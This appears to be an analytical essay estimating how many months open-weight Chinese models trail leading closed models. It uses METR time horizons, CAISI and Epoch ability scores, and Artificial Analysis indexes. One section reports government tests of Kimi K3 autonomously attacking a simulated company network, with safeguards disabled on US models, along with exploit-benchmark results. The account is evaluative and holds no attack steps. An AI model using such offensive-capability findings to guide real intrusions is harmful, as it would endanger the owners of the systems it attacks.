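The main weakness is the assumption that runs are independent. In METR's repeated runs, GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks near its time horizon and never solved another third. If its runs were independent, with the same 50% chance on every task, a second run would raise the share of tasks solved at least once from 50% to 75%. With METR's split, and an even chance on the remaining tasks, a second run would raise it to only 58%, and further runs could not raise it above 67%.

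K2 Thinking's 50% horizon of 58 minutes and 80% horizon of 12 minutes also suggest that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. If every minute of human work carried the same risk of failure, its 80% horizon would be about 19 minutes. A mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the shorter horizon, because the model would fail some short tasks and pass some long ones.

Suppose that, among tasks of 2 hours 18 minutes, K2 Thinking always solves 20%, solves another 24% half the time and never solves the remaining 56%. It would average 32% in a single run, 38% with a second run and at most 44% with unlimited runs, still short of GPT-5's 50% in a single run. These shares are invented, but they show how a model can seem, from a fitted curve, to need only two runs to match another when no number of runs would be enough.

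After a reader objected to the assumption, louismegatron looked at the success rates on individual tasks longer than an hour and accepted that the method was flawed. Beyond a certain length, K2 Thinking almost always failed, including on tasks that Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could complete. This conclusion rests on an AI-generated chart, and the post gives no figures from it, so the analysis is worth repeating independently. The conclusion does fit METR's findings for GPT-5. The reader also pointed out that if retries worked so well, the closed models would benefit too.

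A second run also helps only if someone can tell which answer is right. METR's scoring program can detect when a run has succeeded, but a user often can't. If one of two answers is correct and the user picks at random, the overall success rate with two runs is *p*² + *p*(1 − *p*), which equals *p*, the same as with one run. If the user picks the correct answer 80% of the time, K2 Thinking's success rate on the 2-hour-18-minute task would be about 45%, even with independent runs.

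Repeated runs make the most sense when a program can check the result cheaply and thoroughly. For MiniMax's matrix code, for example, a script measured the speed of every version. For a market analysis, a person would have to read both reports, and the extra reading would usually cost more than the model's own work.

### Kimi K3 on a 20-hour network attack

In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network with about 20 machines. The agent starts with access to the network and must complete a chain of 32 steps without help. The institutes estimate that a human expert would need about 20 hours. They limited each attempt to 100 million tokens.

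| Model | Average step reached, out of 32 | Complete attacks in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Most cyber-capable US models | 28.5 | 6 and 7 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | – |

The steps form a single sequence, so this test comes closer than any other outside test of a Kimi model to a long chain of dependent work. Each step is a stage of the attack and may take many tool calls. K3 did clearly better than GLM-5.2, which had been the most capable open-weight model in this field in June, and clearly worse than the best American models.

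A modest difference in reliability at each step could produce these results. If every step were equally hard, an agent with an error rate of about 4% per step would complete 17 steps on average, and one with an error rate of about 0.7% would complete 28.5. The first agent would finish the whole attack about 25% of the time and the second about 80% of the time. The actual completion rates were somewhat lower, perhaps because some steps are much harder than others, but ten attempts are too few to be sure.

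With so few attempts, K3's true completion rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. Its gap to the two best American models is still unlikely to be due to chance. If all three were equally good, K3 would have at most one of their 14 combined successes less than 1% of the time. Picking the two best American models after the tests slightly exaggerates their lead, but the difference in average steps also favors them.

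K3's one complete attack doesn't give it a 20-hour time horizon, because that would require a 50% success rate and K3 succeeded 10% of the time, on a single scenario. The result also can't be converted into a shorter horizon without knowing how steeply K3's success rate falls as tasks get longer. If it fell as steeply as K2 Thinking's, a 10% success rate at 20 hours would imply a horizon of about 1 hour 40 minutes. With Opus 4.5's more gradual decline, the same result would imply less than half an hour.

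Refusals don't explain K3's lower score. The institutes switched off the system-level safeguards on the American models, and K3's own safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attack. It's unclear whether the token limit lowered K3's score, because the institutes don't say how many of its attempts used up all their tokens. The limit is twice the 50 million tokens that UK AISI allowed in its earlier experiment with large budgets, but if most of the failed attempts reached it, K3 might get further with a higher one.

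The hosting arrangement also adds uncertainty. The institutes tested K3 before its weights were public, and they say the hosting limited them to a selection of their cyber tests. They could now run the model on their own machines, which would let them use the full set and check for serving faults.

Real networks are also harder to attack than this one. Nobody defended the simulated network, it had no defensive software, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. Its designers had made sure that a route to the end existed. The institutes conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. Adding defenders would presumably lower every model's score and might change the gaps between them, since an agent that makes many failed attempts is easier to notice.

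K3 was further behind on ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University that measures how far a model can get in exploiting 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser. K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, but it never achieved the most serious outcome, which the most capable models achieved for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. The institutes also combine cyber results into an overall rating for each model. K3's rating is based only on ExploitBench, so it is less certain than the others.

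Moonshot hadn't published a cybersecurity score at launch, so these results don't contradict a specific claim. K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on most of Moonshot's launch benchmarks, but the results show that those benchmarks did not predict performance well on this kind of long task.

The security company Irregular hosted K3 itself, so its results don't have the same hosting problem. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that, of the open-weight models the company had tested, K3 was the first to solve any of its multi-stage attack scenarios, though K3 solved none of the company's harder tasks on real targets.

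## Converting scores into months behind closed models

Test results can show that Kimi K3 trails the best closed models, but policymakers usually ask by how many months. Estimates made soon after K3's launch range from just over one month to about eight. Most of that spread comes from the choice of tests, few of which involve long tasks.

### What a lag measures

A lag is how long ago the leading models reached a follower's current level. scaling01 calls this the backward-looking gap. The forward-looking gap is the time the follower will need to reach the leaders' current level, so it is a forecast.

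The two gaps differ when the leader and the follower improve at different speeds. If the leader is *G* points ahead and improves by *a* points a month, while the follower improves by *b* points a month, then:

backward-looking gap = *G* / *a*

forward-looking gap = *G* / *b*

scaling01 estimates that Anthropic, excluding its Mythos Preview model, gains 18.1 points a year on Epoch AI's index and that Moonshot gains 13.8. At those rates, a six-point lead for Anthropic means that it reached Moonshot's current score four months ago (the backward-looking gap) and that Moonshot would need just over five months to reach Anthropic's current score (the forward-looking gap).

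A follower's score rarely equals an earlier model's, so a nearest-model estimate uses the leading models that scored just below and just above the follower. The Decoder reported that K3 scored 57 on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index in July. Claude Opus 4.8, released 49 days before K3, scored 56, and Claude Fable 5, released 37 days before K3, scored 60. American models passed K3's score between those two releases, so the lag was 1.2 to 1.6 months.

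A trend-line estimate fits a line to each side's record-setting models and measures the time between the lines. scaling01 gets 2.9 months this way on the same index. Trend lines depend less on when any one model was released, but they can hide a real jump in ability, and scaling01 concedes that this could be unfair to K3.

Zvi Mowshowitz points out that a lag also grows by a day for every day the follower releases nothing. Epoch AI scores an open Qwen model that Alibaba released in July 2025 at 145.3. OpenAI's o3 had passed that level 100 days earlier, so the lag was 3.3 months. When Kimi K2 Thinking came out in November with almost the same score, the lag had doubled to 6.7 months.

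Charts that measure open models' lag only on release days therefore show it at its smallest. For example, yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* plots only the 23 open models, out of 324, that beat every earlier open model.

Some estimates of the lag compare Chinese models with American ones, and others compare open models with closed ones. The results are usually similar because the best open models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American, though Alibaba has kept some strong models closed. A comparison of open and closed models should measure the lag to the day the weights come out. K3's weights came out 11 days after its launch, which would raise its lag on Artificial Analysis' index to between 1.6 and 2.0 months.

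### CAISI's ability scores

CAISI combines its benchmarks with item response theory (IRT), a method from exam design that estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty together. Here the students are AI models and the questions are benchmark tasks. CAISI uses the simplest version:

*p* = σ(*θ* − *δ*)

In this formula, *p* is the chance that the model solves the task, *θ* is the model's ability, *δ* is the task's difficulty, and σ is the same function as in METR's curve. When *θ* equals *δ*, the model has a 50% chance of solving the task. The fitting program searches for the abilities and difficulties that best predict the whole table of results.

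CAISI then converts ability into points, so that a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. In May 2026, CAISI gave GPT-5.5 a score of 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro a score of 800. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by 10^(460/400), or about 14. Claude Opus 4.6, at 999, has about three times V4 Pro's odds. These are the chances that the formula predicts on a single task:

| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
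|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26% | 61% |
| 50% | 76% | 93% |
| 90% | 97% | 99% |

The 14-fold difference in odds applies to one task at a time, so it shouldn't be used to predict a benchmark score. A benchmark mixes easy and hard tasks, which makes the difference in overall odds smaller. Suppose V4 Pro has a 10% chance on half the tasks and a 90% chance on the rest, for an average of 50%. With 14 times the odds on each task, GPT-5.5 would average 80%, which is only four times the odds overall. The 14-fold figure can therefore be consistent with CAISI's own benchmark results. Excluding a mathematics test on which GPT-5.5 scored 100%, its odds were never more than about five times V4 Pro's.

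CAISI gives equal weight to five domains (cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and to each benchmark within a domain. If the nine tests in the May evaluation were the only ones, ARC-AGI-2 would make up a fifth of the result and PortBench a tenth. The actual shares may differ because CAISI fitted the scores to 16 benchmarks, including older ones.

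V4 Pro scored level with GPT-5, which was then about eight months old. CAISI's trend lines also put the American frontier roughly eight months ahead. The margin of error on V4 Pro's score is ±28 points. The American frontier rose by about 460 points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, or nearly 60 points a month, so that margin equals only about half a month of progress.

A poor harness could have a slightly larger effect. CAISI's set-up may have lowered V4 Pro's score on SWE-bench Verified by about five percentage points relative to Opus 4.6. That equals about 50 points on the ability scale. A similar handicap on every test would add almost a month to the lag, so it couldn't account for most of the eight months.

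In July, CAISI found Z.ai's GLM-5.2 level overall with GPT-5.2, which was six months old. The gap for V4 Pro had been eight months, but some of the improvement could come from a change in the tests, because the July evaluation listed none for abstract reasoning, where V4 Pro had done badly. In cybersecurity, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, which was four months old.

### Epoch's Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* is also based on item response theory, but it predicts a model's score on a whole benchmark and adds a slope for each benchmark:

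expected score = σ(slope × (ability − difficulty))

A benchmark's difficulty is the ability a model needs to score 50% on it, and its slope determines how quickly scores rise with ability. A model 10 points above the difficulty should score 73% if the slope is 0.1 and 95% if it is 0.3. Benchmarks with steeper slopes are therefore better at showing which of two models with similar ability is stronger.

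The method works even when models were tested on different benchmarks, and Epoch doesn't have to set a weight for each field. The index still isn't neutral, because a field with many benchmarks can influence it more than a field with few.

In Epoch's table, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores exactly 130 and GPT-5 exactly 150, both without a margin of error, so these two models appear to fix the scale. K2 Thinking scores 145.1, between OpenAI's o4-mini at 144.9 and o3 at 146.8. OpenAI released o4-mini and o3 on 16 April 2025, so K2 Thinking's lag is 6.7 months.

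A difference of a few points can change the lag by half a year. K2 Thinking's margin of error runs from 142.5 to 146.9. At the top of that range, the first closed model ahead of it would be o3-pro, and the lag would fall to 4.9 months. At the bottom, K2 Thinking would be about level with o1, and the lag would be almost 11 months.

V4 Pro scored 149.7 on Epoch's index, just below GPT-5's 150, so it lagged by a little over eight months. This supports CAISI's estimate. The two organisations use some of the same benchmarks but different methods and weights.

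Epoch hadn't published a score for K3 when scaling01 estimated one. The first estimate, 158.3, came from converting K3's Artificial Analysis score. Once Epoch had released some of K3's test results, scaling01 combined them with Moonshot's figures and got 155.5, with a 90% interval from 153.9 to 158.2. The second estimate is probably better because it uses results from the kind of benchmark Epoch uses, but it still relies partly on Moonshot's own scores.

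K3's score of 155.5 falls between those of GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, which gives a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months. The trend lines give a lag of 6.1 months. If K3's score were at the top of its interval, it would be slightly ahead of GPT-5.4 Pro's, and the lag based on the nearest models would be shorter than 4.4 months.

scaling01 predicted that Chinese models would reach the level of Claude Mythos Preview around 7 March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced the model, with a range of about 9 to 14 months. Moonshot's own trend line reached that level in late December 2026. An Epoch score for K3.1 Pro would be a good test of that forecast.

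### Why the estimates disagree

The table covers the models with the most useful comparisons. The figures for Epoch's index and METR's horizons, except K3's, are based on release dates and comparisons with the nearest model.

| Model | Basis of the estimate | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Epoch's index | 6.7 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | METR's time horizons | 6.7–8.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek's own benchmarks, as CAISI reads them | 2 |
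| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Artificial Analysis' index, by yaroslavvb | 2.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI's ability score | 8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Epoch's index | Just over 8 |
| GLM-5.2 | Artificial Analysis' index, by yaroslavvb | 3.4 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI's ability score | 6 (4 for cybersecurity) |
| Kimi K3 | Artificial Analysis' index, by scaling01 | 1.2–1.6 (trend line: 2.9) |
| Kimi K3 | Epoch-style score, by scaling01 | 4.4–5.3 (trend line: 6.1) |

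The two K3 rows are the clearest evidence that the choice of tests matters. The same analyst used the same methods on both indexes, but the nearest-model lag more than tripled from one to the other. By scaling01's count, tests of agents and short programming tasks made up 58% of Artificial Analysis' index in July, and K3 does well on those. The Epoch-style score includes FrontierMath, on which K3 did badly.

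For this reason, scaling01 treats the Artificial Analysis index as a measure of everyday usefulness, not general ability. That is a reasonable way to reconcile the figures. K3 could handle a company's routine office work as well as the best closed models of a month or two earlier, but for help with new mathematics it would match only much older ones.

The V4 Pro estimates are harder to reconcile. DeepSeek's own benchmarks and Artificial Analysis' index both give a lag of about two months, while CAISI's and Epoch's scores give about eight. CAISI's result deserves more weight as a measure of general ability because it includes private tests and covers more fields. It is also supported by the similar estimate from Epoch, which has no stake in promoting American technology.

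Release dates introduce a further bias. Anthropic's employees were using a version of Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. According to scaling01, American developers also test their models for safety more thoroughly than Chinese ones, which could add another month to the true lag. Counting this extra time is right when comparing what each country's laboratories can build, but for a customer only the date a model becomes available matters.

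In July, thezvi estimated that K3 was at least four months behind closed models, with a median guess of six. One reason is that K3 was solidly behind Mythos Preview, which had been announced three months earlier, so the lag had to be longer than that. K3's preliminary Epoch-style score also fell between those of Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, exactly on the trend line for Chinese models. He then allowed for the fact that Moonshot ran its tests at maximum effort and that benchmarks tend to overstate K3's practical ability.

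He also separates pretraining, in which a model learns from a large body of text, from the later training that teaches it to reason and use tools. He argues that Moonshot was closer to the frontier in the later training, partly because it learned from the outputs of Claude models. He cites Ryan Greenblatt, who estimated that K3 was about eight months behind, based on the mathematics it could do without writing out its reasoning. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, found K3 about as good at agentic coding as the best public models of early 2026, which implies a lag of roughly 3.5 to 6.5 months.

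These are informed opinions from the first days after launch, when access to K3 was unreliable. Still, six months is close to scaling01's trend-line result, and the reasons for doubting the Artificial Analysis figure are good.

### Estimates based on long tasks

Only METR's time horizons and the simulated network attacks give a lag based mainly on long tasks. K2 Thinking's 58-minute horizon was two minutes longer than that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released 8.4 months earlier. OpenAI's o3 had a clearly longer horizon and came out 6.7 months before K2 Thinking. The lag was therefore between 6.7 and 8.4 months, probably near the upper end.

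A trend-based calculation gives a similar answer. GPT-5's horizon was 2.4 times as long as K2 Thinking's. If horizons double every four months, the rate scaling01 uses, the frontier would have passed K2 Thinking's level five months before GPT-5 came out. Moonshot released K2 Thinking three months after GPT-5, so the total lag is eight months. Both calculations are uncertain because the horizons have wide margins of error, but neither supports the idea that K2 Thinking was nearly level with the best closed models on long tasks.

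UK AISI's cyber tests suggest that lags can be longer on long tasks. Thezvi reports that before K3's release, the institute put open models four to seven months behind on narrow cyber tasks, down from six to ten months a year earlier. On the simulated company network that K3 later attacked, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was about seven months older and wasn't a leading model for cyber work even when it was new.

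GLM-5.2 lagged in cybersecurity by four months on CAISI's score, which comes mostly from separate challenges, and by almost seven months on a long chain of dependent steps. The institute found broadly similar results on its other simulated networks. A longer lag on dependent steps is expected if errors compound, but this evidence covers only one field.

The other estimates contain less evidence about long tasks. PortBench is the closest to a long task in CAISI's suite, and it is in the same software domain as the much shorter tasks in SWE-bench. K3's Epoch-style score combines two agent tests, PostTrainBench and APEX-Agents, with tests of school-level mathematics, science questions, factual recall and chess puzzles.

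Agent Arena, a newer source of evidence, ranks models by what happens in users' own agent sessions. It counts signals such as confirmed successes, complaints, corrections and failed commands, then estimates how much better each model does than average. K3.1 Pro's result covers more than 17,500 long sessions, according to IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. K3.1 Pro scored 5.1% above average, up from 0.9% for K3, and ranked first among open models but thirteenth overall.

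That ranking is useful because users chose the tasks, not Moonshot or a test designer. Converting it into a lag in months would require the release date of the earliest closed model that did at least as well as K3.1 Pro. The model ranked thirteenth, but the entries above it could include several versions of the same few models.

### Is the lag shrinking?

SemiAnalysis finds that each generation starts with a closed model, and that open models take half as long to match it as they did in the previous generation. yaroslavvb's chart also shows the lag shrinking, from 9.8 months for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 to between 2 and 3.5 months for recent releases. By contrast, scaling01's trend lines for China and the US on Epoch's scale never cross.

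These findings can all be true, because SemiAnalysis measures how long open developers take to match one pioneering model, while closed developers keep improving. Open developers could copy each new method faster and still be just as far behind the newest closed models. SemiAnalysis also chose its benchmarks, and a different selection might give a different rate.

A lag measured in months can shrink because the leading models are improving faster, even if the difference in ability stays the same. Epoch AI estimates that the best score on its index rose 90% faster after April 2024 than in the two years before. At the new rate, a gap that used to take ten months to cover takes just over five. thezvi makes this point when he writes that "the months are denser now". But the speedup can't explain all of the decline on yaroslavvb's chart, because most of that decline came after December 2024.

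The forecasts also depend on the index. Using Artificial Analysis' July index, scaling01's trend lines projected that Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027. Artificial Analysis changed its tests that autumn, and the changes show how fragile such a forecast is.

### The gap from April to December 2026

Artificial Analysis changed its index several times during 2026, so the sizes of the gaps below aren't directly comparable. In September, for example, it replaced a customer service test with AutomationBench-AA and moved to a new version of Terminal-Bench (*AI Model & API Providers Analysis*). The April figures come from its *Recent open weights model launches* (2026).

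| Date and version | Best Kimi, DeepSeek or MiniMax model | Leading model | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 April | Kimi K2.6: 54 | GPT-5.5: 60 | 6 |
| 17 July | Kimi K3: 57 | Claude Fable 5: 60 | 3 |
| October, version 4.3 | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 55 | 58 | 3 |
| 27 October, version 5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 46 | Claude Opus 5.5: 58 | 12 |
| Late November, version 5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 46 | Claude Fable 5.2: 65 | 19 |

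The jump from 3 points to 12 came entirely from the new tests. Artificial Analysis (2026) published version 5 four days after Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro, and the leader still scored 58. Version 5 drops GDPval-AA, on which K3.1 Pro had been almost level with Opus 5.5, and draws 60% of its score from tests with private tasks or answers. Four tests explain nearly all of the 12 points:

| Test | Weight | Opus 5.5 | K3.1 Pro | Contribution to the gap |
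|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science: research workflows on a command line | 15% | 59% | 34% | 3.8 |
| HLE-Diamond: a refined version of Humanity's Last Exam | 10% | 68% | 37% | 3.1 |
| FrontierCode 2.0: changes to real software projects | 15% | 46% | At most 28% | At least 2.7 |
| CritPt v2: hard research physics | 10% | 61% | 45% | 1.6 |

FrontierCode is a private test of whether a project's maintainer would accept an agent's change. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 was the best open model, with 28%, so K3.1 Pro can't have scored higher.

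Artificial Analysis' set-up is unlikely to have caused these large differences, because some of them also appear in Moonshot's own figures. IT之家 reproduces a launch table in which K3.1 Pro scores 38.1% on Terminal-Bench-Science, compared with 63.3% for Opus 5.5 and 68.1% for GPT-6 Astra. On HLE-Diamond, it scores 39.4% and Opus 5.5 scores 60.9%. The three-point gap on version 4.3 was accurate for that version's tests but a poor guide to the gap on scientific work.

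Claude Fable 5.2 then widened the gap by another seven points. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* gives its score as 65. The model reaches that score only at its most expensive setting. At the next setting down, it scores 62 and ties with other leading models, according to thezvi's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. K3.1 Pro would be 16 points behind that lower score.

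Effort settings complicate any such comparison. Opus 5.5 scores 58 at maximum effort but only 35 at low effort, which costs about a tenth as much per task. K3.1 Pro scores 46, well above Opus 5.5's low-effort score. Comparing the models at equal cost could therefore show a much smaller gap than comparing their best available scores.

DeepSeek is further behind. V4.1 Flash 1017 scored 32, below Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 5.5 at 36. V4.1 Flash was 26 points behind Opus 5.5 and is now 33 behind Fable 5.2. It was tied with GLM-5.3 as the best downloadable model until Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November. The gap between closed and downloadable models was therefore 26 points when version 5 came out. Eight days later, the release of K3.1 Pro's weights cut it to 12, although no model had changed.

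These gaps can't be converted directly into months without version 5 scores for older closed models. Artificial Analysis launched its Progress Index alongside version 5 to solve this kind of problem by tracking models over time on one continuous scale. The index is the source of a claim in EconoTimes that K3.1 Pro matched a proprietary American model within 93 days.

The 93-day figure is about three months, but EconoTimes doesn't name the American model. If the count ends at K3.1 Pro's launch on 23 October, it starts on 22 July. A model released around then may not have been the leader, and an earlier model may already have reached the same level. In either case, K3.1 Pro would trail the frontier by more than 93 days.

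EconoTimes also reports that Amazon's Ergo reached the level of Claude Fable 5 after 177 days. Ergo and K3.1 Pro were measured against different targets, so the two times don't show which company is further behind. But Ergo's delay shows that an American developer can trail the leaders by almost six months, and that part of what people call a gap between countries is a gap between Anthropic, OpenAI and nearly everyone else.
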